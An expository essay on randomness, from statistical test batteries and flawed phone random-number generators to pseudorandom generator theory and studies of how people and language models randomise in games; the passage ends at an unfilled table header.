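The generator outputs each block in full, so anyone who has seen one block can compute all later bits by repeated cubing. A predictor who knows the formula watches 512 bits and then needs only ten more for a thousandfold gain.

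A predictor can win without cubing anything. The starting number has to be odd, because repeated cubing turns an even one into a string of zeros within six steps. The cube of an odd number leaves the same remainder on division by 8 as the number itself (3³ = 27 = 3 × 8 + 3), so the last three bits of every block are always the same. The last eight bits repeat in a cycle of at most 16 blocks, so the same byte comes back every 1,024 bytes. A file of a million bits contains about 120 such repetitions. Saarinen says that a purely statistical test should be able to detect this, but reports that the battery does not. Comparing each byte with the one 1,024 bytes earlier would expose the fault, but none of the fifteen tests makes that comparison directly.

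A second generator in the appendix squares its number instead of cubing it. The leading bit of each of its 512-bit blocks is biased, and the tests seem to fail to detect that too.

Usable sources can also fail the battery. Physical noise is rarely perfectly balanced or free of correlation, even when most of it is unpredictable, and Saarinen expects the raw output of good physical sources to fail. Conversely, in *A PRNG Shootout*, Vigna recommends a family of fast generators for simulation and similar work that pass every test he and his co-author know of. He warns that these generators are not cryptographically secure.

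Rukhin and colleagues offer the tests as a possible first step, and state that no set of tests can certify a generator or replace cryptanalysis, the study of how one might break it. Saarinen objects that people present the results as sufficient evidence anyway. He cites a 2020 proposal to make random numbers by synthesising DNA, which relied on the tests and included no assessment of entropy or physical security.

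Saarinen urged NIST to withdraw the document. In April 2022, NIST (2022) decided to revise it instead, and in particular to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. NIST had not yet begun work on a draft. Its *Crypto Publication Review Project*, a status page last updated in May 2026, still shows the 2022 decision and no draft. The 2010 version remains available with its software.

A revision would also have to correct mistakes. In *Testing the Tests*, Riesinger and Fuß (2025) found imprecise probability constants, wrong example calculations, inconsistent descriptions of the tests, and bugs in the official code. The constants matter because the tests compute P-values by comparing a file with the frequencies expected from fair bits. If those frequencies are slightly wrong, fair bits will fail when the sample is large enough. NIST corrected one set of these constants in 2014.

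### Phones with poor random numbers

Test batteries remain useful because some generators have gross faults that a simple test can find. The best evidence comes from *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers that collected 1.5 trillion samples of cryptographic operations from about 600 million Android devices over two months in 2024. A small program, limited to one second per run, had each device perform tasks such as signing a message and recorded the results. Since the devices were in everyday use, their manufacturers could not select the samples.

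The program had no direct access to a phone's random numbers, so the researchers computed them from the signatures. In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the signer draws a fresh secret number, called a nonce, for each signature and combines it with the private key and the message. Anyone who has the private key can compute the nonce from the signature, so the researchers supplied the phones with a private key they already knew for about half of the tests. Poor nonces are dangerous because anyone who can guess the nonce can compute the private key from the signature.

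Moghimi and colleagues joined the numbers from all phones with the same model and software into one sequence of at least 640 kilobytes. They divided each sequence into blocks of 128 kilobytes and ran the SP 800-22 tests and a few others on each block. Every block yields 704 P-values, and about seven of these should fall below the usual threshold of 0.01 even if the numbers are perfectly random. The researchers computed about 1.8 billion P-values, so at that threshold, perfectly random numbers would have produced about 18 million failures. They used a threshold of one in a billion instead, at which chance alone should produce about two. They counted a group of phones as failing only if at least two of its P-values fell below this threshold.

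For ECDSA nonces, 30 of 48,004 groups failed, involving 20 of the 434 chipsets. Tests on three other kinds of random number added 12 failures. The worst results came from one phone with a Mediatek MT6739WW chipset, which failed thousands of individual tests. Some byte values appeared far too often in its output and others far too rarely, and about 12 kilobytes were enough to show this. The problem extended beyond one defective phone. Four Mediatek chipsets gave poor numbers across 14 combinations of model and software, and six Qualcomm chipsets did so across eight.

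Chance cannot plausibly explain these failures, but the tests do not identify the cause. A good generator can still yield poor nonces if software misuses its output. MediaTek replied that the affected products run security software from phone makers or other companies.

The passes are weaker evidence because joining the output of many phones can hide a fault that links successive numbers on one phone. Some of the same chipsets failed again when phones with enough data were tested individually, but even in those tests the numbers were not necessarily consecutive.

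In another part of the study, Moghimi and colleagues ran 16 tests for known weaknesses on 505 million public keys for the encryption scheme RSA and found 94 weak ones. Google traced these to a flaw it had already fixed. A general test of the bits would have been very unlikely to detect such a small fraction of weak keys.

### Modelling the source

An evaluator can often learn which faults to expect by studying how a device makes its bits. The result is a stochastic model, a mathematical description of the source that specifies a family of probability distributions, which should include the true one.

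The photon device's detectors cannot register another photon for a moment after each hit. The parameters of its model are this dead time and the rate at which photons arrive. If the rate doubles, the model predicts that the share of bits that match the previous bit should fall from about 48 percent to about 46 percent. The evaluator can change the rate and test for this specific drop instead of searching through a million patterns.

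The model also shows how much unpredictability is left. If the best guess at the next bit is right 52 percent of the time, each raw bit has a min-entropy of −log₂ 0.52, or about 0.94 bits. The designer can then add a step that compresses the raw bits into fewer, almost perfectly fair ones.

Nobody can determine this figure from the output alone. Schindler (2012), of the German information security agency BSI, points out that entropy cannot be measured like temperature or voltage, and that no general method of estimating it exists. Any estimate assumes something about the process. For instance, an evaluator who assumes that successive bits are independent will conclude that the photon device produces a full bit of entropy per output bit, since zeros and ones are equally common. Barker and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy estimate requires knowing how the noise is produced, and that statistics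 on the output can serve only as a sanity check.

Schindler's *Overview of AIS 20/31* calls the stochastic model the core of every evaluation of a physical generator under the German rules. The international standard ISO/IEC (2019) also requires one. According to Saarinen, the American standards have so far suggested such models without requiring them. NIST plans to give them more emphasis.

To check a model, the evaluator needs the raw output, before any processing. Devices often process it with a cryptographic hash function, whose output looks random whatever the input. If the noise source failed and the device kept hashing its own previous output, it would produce no new entropy, because a deterministic calculation cannot create any. Tests on the finished bits would not detect the failure.

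The American standard requires a million consecutive raw samples, plus a thousand more after each of a thousand restarts. The restarts can reveal that a device starts with much the same bits each time someone switches it on, which a single long recording cannot show.

A model can also include what other people may know about the noise. ETSI describes a quantum device that always produces zeros and ones with equal probability, but has noise both in preparing its particles and in measuring them. If the noise in each step reaches about 29 percent, an opponent with the right information about it could predict every bit, and counting the zeros and ones would not reveal this.

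The model is an assumption, and it can stop being true as components age or temperatures change. Some units also leave the factory with defects. Certified devices therefore keep running simple tests on their raw bits while in use. One test raises an alarm if the same value comes up too many times in a row, and another if one value becomes too common. These tests cover very few patterns, but those patterns are the ones a failing noise source is likely to produce.

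Evaluators can take this approach only if they can examine the source. They can measure a detector's dead time in a laboratory, but they have no comparable model of how Bob or a tax official picks between heads and tails, so they have to test the choices by betting against them. A deterministic generator has no noise to model. Evaluators can study its algorithm and check that a given seed produces the right output, but after that, whether the output is unpredictable depends on who knows the seed.

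## What do pseudorandom generators change?

Suppose Bob wants to play a million rounds of matching pennies but is willing to toss a coin only 128 times. He can use the tosses as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string that efficient tests cannot distinguish from a random one. There are only 2¹²⁸ seeds, so the million bits have a min-entropy of at most 128 bits, and nearly every million-bit string can never appear.

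An opponent with unlimited computing power could exploit this. She would split her capital equally among 2¹²⁸ predictors, one for each seed. One of them is never wrong, so she would multiply her capital at least a thousandfold after 138 bits. But a computer that tried a billion billion seeds a second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all. Bob's early plays contain enough information to identify his seed, and he is safe only because nobody can do the computation in time.

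### Tests and predictors

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient deterministic algorithm that turns a random seed into a longer string that is computationally indistinguishable from fair random bits. To define indistinguishable, let a test be any program that reads a string and outputs 1 or 0, and let ε be the difference between its probability of outputting 1 on the generator's output and on fair random bits. The generator's output is indistinguishable from fair random bits if ε is negligible for every efficient test. Budinich and Fortnow count a test as efficient if the number of logic gates it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length n. They count ε as negligible if, for every fixed power k, it stays below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough.

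"Every efficient test" covers far more than a test battery does, because it includes programs that contain the generator's own formula. The generator that repeatedly cubes a 512-bit number doesn't meet this definition, since a short program can check whether cubing the first block gives the second.

Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali proposed a definition closer to Alice's situation. A generator passes the next-bit test if, for every i, no efficient predictor that has seen the first i − 1 bits can guess bit i with probability noticeably above one half. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that the two definitions are equivalent.

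It is easy to turn a predictor into a test that distinguishes the generator's output from fair random bits. If the predictor guesses bit i of the output correctly with probability ½ + a, the test can run it and answer 1 whenever the guess is right. The test answers 1 with probability ½ + a on the generator's output and ½ on fair random bits, so ε = a.

### The hybrid argument

The other direction turns a test into a predictor. Suppose a test answers 1 more often on n bits from the generator than on n fair random bits, by a margin of ε. Imagine replacing the fair bits with the generator's bits one at a time, from the left. Hybrid i consists of the first i bits of the generator's output followed by n − i coin tosses, so hybrid 0 is entirely fair and hybrid n comes entirely from the generator. If pᵢ is the probability that the test answers 1 on hybrid i, then

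(p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁) = pₙ − p₀ = ε.

These n differences add up to ε, so at least one is ε/n or larger. Alice can find a suitable i by running the generator on her own seeds and recording how often the test outputs 1 on each hybrid.

She then waits to see the first i − 1 bits of Bob's string. She tosses a coin to get a provisional guess at bit i, fills the remaining places with more coin tosses, and runs the test. If the test outputs 1, she keeps her guess. Otherwise she reverses it.

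If her provisional guess is right, the string is an example of hybrid i, and the test answers 1 with probability pᵢ. Let q be the probability that it answers 1 if the guess is wrong. Hybrid i − 1 has a coin toss in place i, which matches the generator's bit half the time, so pᵢ₋₁ = ½(pᵢ + q). Alice ends up right if she keeps a right guess or reverses a wrong one, which has probability

½pᵢ + ½(1 − q) = ½ + (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁) ≥ **½ + ε/n**.

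For example, a generator might output two seed bits followed by a third bit that makes the number of ones even. The test "is the number of ones even?" always returns 1 on the generator's output and returns 1 half the time on fair bits, so ε = ½. The probabilities that it returns 1 on the four hybrids are ½, ½, ½ and 1, so the whole difference arises at the third bit. Alice guesses that bit, keeps her guess if the number of ones is even, flips it otherwise, and is always right.

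Alice's advantage can be far smaller when the strings are longer. Suppose a test answers 1 on 60 percent of a generator's million-bit strings and on half of all fair ones. Someone who bets directly on the test's answers needs about 343 strings for a thousandfold gain. The hybrid argument guarantees Alice an advantage of only one in ten million on one bit per string. With that advantage, she would need about 350 trillion strings. Yao's theorem still holds because dividing a noticeable ε by n cannot make it negligible.

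The loss matters more in derandomisation, which replaces an algorithm that uses random bits with one that does not. The usual method runs the algorithm on the generator's output for every possible seed and takes the majority answer, so each extra bit of seed doubles the work. Doron, Moshkovitz and colleagues explained in *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* (2026) that constructions relying on the hybrid argument need seeds of at least 3 log₂ n bits. For a million bits, that means 60 bits of seed and about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas the ideal would be little more than 20 bits and a million runs.

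Doron and colleagues avoid part of this loss for tests they call insensitive, in which changing one random bit of a string that passes rarely makes it fail. Suppose such a test rejects every string the generator can produce but very few strings overall. They turn it into a predictor that is right at least 56 percent of the time, however long the string is. The predictor receives every bit except one at a random position, and it tries both values for the missing bit. If the test rejects only one version, that version must be the real string. If both versions get the same result, the predictor keeps changing the same randomly chosen bits in both until the results differ, then guesses the missing bit from the version that now fails.

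For tests in general, the question remains open. Doron and colleagues also prove that any method that uses the test only by running it must use a larger predictor to get a large advantage. Their result doesn't help Alice, because she has to bet before Bob has played the later bits.

### Stretching a seed

A generator that adds a single bit to its seed is enough to build one with longer output. Bob runs the one-bit generator, plays the last bit of its output, keeps the rest as his next seed, and repeats. A second hybrid argument shows that n repetitions increase the best test's ε at most n-fold, so ε stays negligible.

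The extra bit can come from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but which no efficient program can reverse on a typical input. Raising a number to a power and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime is a candidate. With the tiny prime 17, Bob can start from a secret number x between 1 and 16 and repeatedly replace it with the remainder of 5ˣ. At each step, he adds up some digits of x in binary and plays 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. Which digits he uses is the other part of his seed. With a starting number of 7 and the second and fourth digits, he gets:

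| Secret number | In binary | Digits used | Bit played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0111 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1010 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1001 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 1100 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0100 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 13 | 1101 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Alice can reverse a step here by trying all sixteen numbers. If the prime has a thousand digits, Bob can still compute the next number quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to reverse the step on a conventional computer. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that anyone who can predict the sum of a random selection of digits noticeably better than chance can also reverse the function.

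Budinich and Fortnow give a generator of this kind that releases its bits in the opposite order, from the last number to the first, which makes its security easier to see. Even if Alice knew the current number in full, she would have to reverse the function to learn anything about the next bit. By Yao's theorem, no efficient test can then tell the whole string from fair random bits. A test can read the string in either direction, so Bob can safely play the bits in the order he computes them.

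### Generators in everyday use

Computing a large power for every bit is slow, so practical generators use the faster components of ordinary encryption. The US standard SP 800-90A specifies generators built on hash functions and on block ciphers, which scramble blocks of bits according to a secret key. NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025) announced a revision that will add a design based on SHAKE, a family of hash functions whose output can be any length.

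In a block-cipher design, the seed supplies a secret key and a starting number. The generator encrypts that number and each one after it, and outputs the results. With the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used block cipher, each step gives 128 bits. Under one key, different numbers always give different blocks, whereas fair random blocks would probably include a repeat after a few times 2⁶⁴ blocks. The generator therefore has to change its key long before then. It can do so after every request by encrypting a few more numbers and using the results as its next key and starting number. This also prevents a thief who copies the generator's internal state from working out its earlier output.

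A thief who steals the generator's state can compute all later output until the generator reseeds by mixing new random bits into that state. It has to add many bits at once. If it adds one bit before each block of output, the thief can try both values and see which gives the right block, so recovering 128 bits takes only 256 attempts. If the generator saves up 128 bits and mixes them in all at once, the thief has to search 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

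A strong cipher cannot make up for a seed that is easy to guess. If Bob's seed is the time of day in seconds, it has only 86,400 possible values. Alice can run a predictor for each value on a laptop, and the pool of predictors reaches a thousandfold gain after 27 bits.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Johan Håstad, Russell Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that either exists. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Checking whether a seed produces a given string is easy, so if P equalled NP, finding the seed would be easy too. Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on typical inputs,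 not only on the worst ones.

The question was still open on 4 November 2026, according to Lance Fortnow's blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A week earlier, the same blog had covered OpenAI's disproof of the exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than that but still far faster than any fixed power of the number of variables, and that the algorithm does not speed up NP problems in general. One-way functions may therefore still exist.

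A generator built on AES needs a more specific assumption, that nobody without the key can efficiently tell the cipher from a random shuffling of blocks. The evidence is that people have tried to break AES for a quarter of a century and failed. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles each block in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that an AI model had sped up the best attack of its kind on seven-round AES by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still impractical, since it requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ inputs of the attacker's choice, and it does not extend to the full cipher.

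The cryptographer Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, thinks the model's failure to find a stronger attack may be the more significant result. He expects established ciphers and hash functions to hold because their designers removed any mathematical structure an attacker could use to describe the computation more simply. This is a good reason to think AI's successes in mathematics will not carry over directly to breaking ciphers, but his expectation is still a forecast, and forecasts about AI have a poor record. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, yet within five years it was finding proofs itself.

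Newer results fit the same pattern so far. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that Meta used AI to extend a statistical test of a weakened version of the cipher AEGIS-128L from two rounds to four, and found no weakness in the full cipher. The new test needs only 65,536 encryptions, while the earlier one needed every permitted input.

Bob's generator based on powers is weaker because a large quantum computer could reverse its steps. Cryptographers expect problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to be safer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on two encryption standards that rely on such problems. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. According to a panel of cryptographers,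 the work gives conventional computers no new way to attack widely used lattice-based encryption.

### Uses of a short seed

A pseudorandom generator lets an agent with few random bits play a long mixed strategy. If Alice had unlimited computing power, Bob, with only 128 coin tosses, would lose at least 999,872 pennies on average over a million rounds. If she is limited to efficient computation and one-way functions exist, Budinich and Fortnow show that her expected winnings per round are negligible. The proof turns Alice's strategy into a test that plays it against a given string and outputs 1 if she wins a particular round. She wins half the time against fair random bits, so if she did noticeably better against the generator, the test would distinguish its output from random bits.

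If one-way functions don't exist, this saving disappears. Hubáček and colleagues prove that in any repeated two-player zero-sum game, an efficient opponent could then reconstruct a player's few random bits from the player's moves and profit from the shortage. They leave open how much such an opponent could win.

An algorithm, unlike a player in a game, has no opponent trying to guess its random bits. In October 2026, OpenAI proved that L = BPL, meaning that algorithms with very little memory can do without random bits. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists this among 372 major problems that the company's AI had solved, and Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that a version for the proof checker Lean followed. The theorem doesn't help Bob, because if he plays without random bits, Alice can run his program and win every round.

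Generators also let engineers repeat a simulation exactly. If a simulated bridge collapses in one run out of fifty thousand, an engineer can enter the same seed and watch that run again, or strengthen the bridge and test it against the same gusts of wind. The seed need not be secret, so a fast generator with no cryptographic strength is often enough. But such a generator can distort the results, and by the late 1980s physicists had evidence that a few common ones did so in simulations of magnets. A generator that meets the cryptographic definition avoids this problem. If an efficient simulation gave noticeably different results with it than with fair random bits, the simulation would be an efficient test that distinguishes the two, which the definition rules out.

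An auditor can use a seed to check past choices. Suppose the tax official draws a seed, lets a generator pick 500 of 10,000 returns, and discloses the seed after the audits. The auditor runs the same program on the same list and compares the selections. If the generator picked a friend's return and the official left it out, this one comparison reveals it. A predictor who instead bets at fair odds each year that the return will be left out needs about 135 years for a thousandfold gain, because an honest draw would leave it out 95 percent of the time. The official has to record any bits added by reseeding and use a new seed the next year, since anyone who knows the old one can compute what comes next.

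Recomputing the selection shows that it follows from the seed, but not that the official drew the seed by chance. An official who wants to audit an enemy can keep trying seeds until one selects the enemy, which will take about twenty attempts on average. Publishing a commitment to the seed before anyone files a return would make this harder.

### What a predictor can still refute

When Bob uses a generator, his claim to be tossing a fair coin for every bit is false, but no efficient predictor is expected to refute it without the seed. If Alice goes broke betting on Bob's bits, she therefore learns nothing about whether he used a coin or a generator. Anyone who has the seed can predict every bit, and ten correct predictions are enough to refute the claim.

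If she reaches 1,000 against a generator that uses full-strength AES, she is more likely to know something about the seed than to have been lucky or to have found an attack that cryptographers have missed. Bob may have chosen the seed badly, his computer may have leaked it, or the software's designer may have built in a trapdoor that reveals it.

Bob could even use an all-zero seed and announce it to everyone. The definition of a pseudorandom generator guarantees nothing about the output from a fixed seed, but that output would almost certainly pass a battery of statistical tests anyway, because the tests don't try out seeds.

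## How random are the bits that people and language models produce?

A pseudorandom generator needs a random seed, which an agent without a source of randomness has to make up. Many agents use no generator and pick each move as they go. Researchers test such choices for bias and for dependence on earlier choices. People in laboratories mostly avoid gross bias but not dependence. Language models tend to be heavily biased when they answer one question at a time, and to produce dependent choices when they can see their earlier answers.

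### People in the laboratory

In 1987 Barry O'Neill published an experiment using a card game that many later studies have reused. Two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and both show one card at once. The first player wins if both show the joker, or if they show two different cards and neither is a joker. Otherwise the second player wins. In the game's only equilibrium, both players show the joker 40 percent of the time and each other card 20 percent of the time, and the first player wins 40 percent of the rounds. O'Neill had 25 pairs of students play 105 rounds each for a nickel a round. The first players won about 41 percent of the rounds, and the cards came up roughly as often as the theory predicts.

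Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, examined the order of the moves in the same data. They found strong evidence that players' successive choices were correlated. Several players' choices also depended on their opponents' earlier moves. Brown and Rosenthal infer that these players did not believe their opponents were playing the equilibrium strategy, because equilibrium moves are drawn independently and past moves would not help predict the next one. The players came no closer to equilibrium as they gained experience.

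Players might fail to play the equilibrium mix because they know it but cannot produce it in their heads, or because they are aiming at a different mix. *Mixed Strategy Play and the Minimax Hypothesis* (Shachat, 2002) distinguished these explanations by letting players of O'Neill's game specify the mix they wanted. The mixes they chose did not match the equilibrium either, so a perfect source of randomness would not have been enough to correct their play.

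### People who play for a living

Professional athletes have more practice and more at stake. Researchers can test their play without knowing the exact payoffs, because a player at equilibrium must expect the same payoff from each action they randomize over. A tennis player's serves to the receiver's left and right should therefore win equally often. If serves to the left won more often, the server should aim there more.

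Mark Walker and John Wooders applied this test to ten professional matches in 2001. They split each match into four series of points, according to who was serving and from which side of the court. The two win rates differed significantly at the 5 percent level in only one of the 40 series, and chance alone would produce about two such differences. But successive serves were not independent, because the servers switched the direction of their serves too often. The two results are compatible because a pattern doesn't lower the server's win rate until the receiver notices it.

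*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) found that penalty kicks in football passed both tests. Players' success rates were statistically the same for every choice, and their choices were independent of their earlier ones. The scoring rates in about 1,400 kicks imply that kickers should aim at their stronger side 61 percent of the time, and they did so 60 percent of the time. A player's penalties are usually days or weeks apart, which may make it easier to avoid a pattern than in tennis, where the next serve follows within a minute.

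*Nash at Wimbledon* examines a much larger sample of tennis, about half a million serves, and finds more mixed results. Its test includes a random step, so the same data can give different results. At the 5 percent level, the test almost never rejected equal win rates for men's second serves, but it rejected them 16 percent of the time for women's second serves and 45 percent of the time for women's first serves. Even so, the women came far closer to the theory than O'Neill's students did.

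The skill may not carry over to unfamiliar games. In 2008 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional footballers played O'Neill's game almost as the theory predicts, while students did not. In 2010 Wooders and, in a separate study, Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley rejected the hypothesis that professionals played the equilibrium in the laboratory.

### Machines that predicted people

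In the early 1950s D. W. Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a machine that played matching pennies against colleagues and visitors. It kept track of whether the player had won each of the last two rounds and whether he had made the same move in both. For each of the eight combinations, it recorded whether the player then repeated his move or switched. When the machine found a consistent habit, it assumed the player would follow it. Otherwise it moved at random.

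The machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53.3 percent. A gambler who bet 6.5 percent of her capital on each of its guesses would have multiplied her money about a billionfold. The machine started with no information about its opponents and made some of its guesses at random, so the players were probably more predictable than this score suggests.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version that remembered only the last two occasions for each combination. When the two machines played each other, with a third machine as umpire, Shannon's won about 55% of the rounds.

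### Why sampling does not make a model random

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and a sampler draws one at random with those probabilities. A coin toss from the model is therefore only as fair as the probabilities the sampler receives. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the answer "1", the sampler will draw a 1 about 99 times in a hundred, so the result is almost certain in advance even though the draw is random.

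In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro in a hundred separate requests to answer 1 with probability 45 percent and 0 otherwise. It answered 1 only twice. As they raised the stated probability, the answers stayed almost all 0 up to 50 percent, then became almost all 1. Seven other models behaved much the same way.

A setting called the temperature controls how varied the sampler's draws are. A temperature of T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 2, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 10 to 1, so the favoured answer still comes up 91 percent of the time. Yang and Zhang set Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest value allowed, and it made essentially no difference.

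Models that write out their reasoning before answering are often even more predictable. Random sampling changes the wording of the reasoning, but the answer hardly varies if almost every version ends by picking the likelier option. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with a single correct answer causes or strengthens this tendency, but they did not test this.

Newer models had similar trouble when no option was better than another. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, told seven models to choose at random among equivalent options, without reasoning, and repeated each of 200 questions 50 times. They measured the Shannon entropy of the answers as a share of the maximum, so perfectly even choices would score 1. Scores on English text questions ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78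 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi scored only 0.18 on Chinese text questions, so the language of a question can change how predictable a model is.

### Following a stated probability

An agent that fails to randomise in a game may have chosen the wrong mix of moves or failed to carry out the right one. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate these two failures in language models. It covers three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three offered as a service (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). None of the six is its developer's most capable model.

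In one task, with no opponent and no prizes, Foster gave the model two letters and told it to choose one with a stated probability and the other with the remaining probability. Foster used nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100, with 480 decisions at each for the downloadable models and 120 for the others. Foster started a new conversation for each decision and varied the letters and their order.

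When the models reasoned first, how often they chose a letter differed from the stated probability by 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points on average. The models came close to always taking the likelier letter. An agent that did so, and split evenly when neither letter was likelier, would miss by 15.4 points. When the probabilities were unequal, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini never chose the less likely letter, while Luna chose it in 6 of 960 decisions and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. If an agent followed an instruction to choose a letter three times in four, an opponent who always guessed that letter would be right 75 percent of the time, but against these models the opponent would almost always have been right.

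Qwen's average error rose from 9.1 points when it answered at once to 18.4 when it reasoned first. The reasoning often included a pretend random draw. Foster searched the replies for such wording and found it in 65 percent of Gemma's and 82 percent of Nemotron's, but both models still rarely chose the less likely option.

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. They used it in nearly every decision, typically choosing the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. The average error fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Even a perfect randomiser would have an error of 1.3 points in the larger samples and 2.5 in the smaller ones by chance, so the models' results were nearly indistinguishable from its results.

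Raising the temperature was a poor substitute for the tool, because it pushes choices towards an even split whatever the target. In a game where Gemma should have chosen one action 12.5 percent of the time, that action's share rose from 28 to 32 percent when Foster raised the temperature. Gemma's answers were unusable 13 percent of the time at a temperature of 2.

### Choices in a row

A model can't balance one answer against another across separate conversations, so Foster also had each model make ten decisions in a row while seeing its earlier choices. With a stated probability of one half, five of the six models now chose the named letter between 49 and 55 percent of the time, so a test that only counts letters would detect little bias in their choices.

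These five models achieved this balance by alternating. They switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, whereas a fair coin would switch in half. A predictor who always bets on a switch would need only about 36 bits for a thousandfold gain against the least regular model, and 11 against the most regular. Nemotron instead switched too rarely, in 41 percent of decisions, and it still chose the named letter 65 percent of the time.

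All 48 of Gemma's ten-choice sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen's. A fair coin would produce an even split in about 12 of 48 sequences. Because Gemma's sequences always split evenly, the first nine choices determined the tenth.

When the stated probability was one third, Gemma and Qwen also filled a quota. Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, when about 12 such sequences were again expected by chance. The other four models mostly kept choosing the likelier letter, even when shown their earlier choices.

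Yang and Zhang found similar quotas when they asked for ten answers in one reply. With a stated probability of 15 percent, most models produced exactly one "1" in ten far more often than independent draws would. The first answer was nearly as predictable as an answer requested alone, and the later ones partly compensated for it. They considered taking only the last answer or picking one of the ten at random, but expected both to be unreliable or wasteful.

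### A signature in the bits

Different models leave different patterns in the bits they produce, and these patterns can reveal which model wrote a string. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, standing instructions and numerical precision of 25 downloadable models. They also included five models with their safety training disabled, for a total of 237 configurations. They asked each configuration for random sequences of two symbols, either 0 and 1 or a pair of words such as "car" and "sun", and translated the sequences into bits.

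They computed 57 numbers for each sequence, including 31 statistics from the NIST tests, and trained a classifier on about 300 sequences from each configuration. The classifier identified the right configuration 77 percent of the time when given 32 new sequences, and 60 percent of the time when given eight. A blind guess would be right 0.4 percent of the time. Fair random bits could not be traced to their source this way, because they have the same distribution whoever produces them.

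To explain the signature, Richardeau and colleagues compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two symbols at each position. The two probabilities were generally within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the positions. At the rest, the model's calculation had largely settled the choice before the sampler drew anything. That calculation depends on the model's internal numbers, its instructions and the symbols it has already written, so changing any of these can change the pattern. Lower temperatures leave even less to the sampler, and when the models had no special instructions, the classifier recognised 98 percent of configurations at a temperature of 0.4, compared with 72 percent at 1.0.

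The classifier recognised the source about as often for sequences of 0 and 1 as for sequences of other symbols, even though the binary sequences passed more statistical tests. They passed 74 percent of the NIST tests on average, compared with 46 percent for the others, perhaps because models see many binary strings in training. The classifier did much worse when some samples came from configurations it had never seen. It flagged only 41 percent of those samples as unfamiliar, and 77 percent of its flags were false alarms.

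Recognising a model can help an opponent predict its next bit, because anyone who knows which configuration is playing can run a copy with the same prompt and see what it does.

### Playing against an opponent

Foster also had the models play a lopsided version of matching pennies, in which both players choose A or B. In one set of prizes, the first player earns $80 if both choose A, $20 if both choose B, and $10 if they differ. The second player earns $20 if they differ and $10 if they match. At equilibrium, the first player still chooses A or B with equal probability, because the second player's prizes are the same as before and even odds keep that player indifferent between A and B. The second player must choose A with probability one in eight, so that the $80 prize doesn't make A the better choice for the first player.

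People tend to go for the large prize. In an earlier experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt with the same payoff ratios, 96 percent of first players chose A. Foster's models, reasoning without a random-number tool, chose A in 95 to 99.7 percent of decisions. Many worked out the equilibrium but did not follow it. Foster read 68 replies, including 16 from Gemma, all of which calculated the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In one, the model wrote that it would be tossing a coin at equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

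When the large prize was only $20, which made the game symmetrical, the models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma did so in all 1,440 decisions, and the other models did so in at least 96 percent. Each model, playing first, still chose A about half the time overall, which looked right, but this was because Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts. An opponent who saw the prompt could have predicted almost every move.

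To measure how much an opponent could gain from predictability, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt in half, using one half to find the opponent's best action and the other to measure how much that action earned. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium earnings, next to the errors from the task with stated probabilities.

| Model | Error without tool (points) | Error with tool (points) | Opponent's gain without tool | Opponent's gain with tool |
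|---|---|---|---|---|
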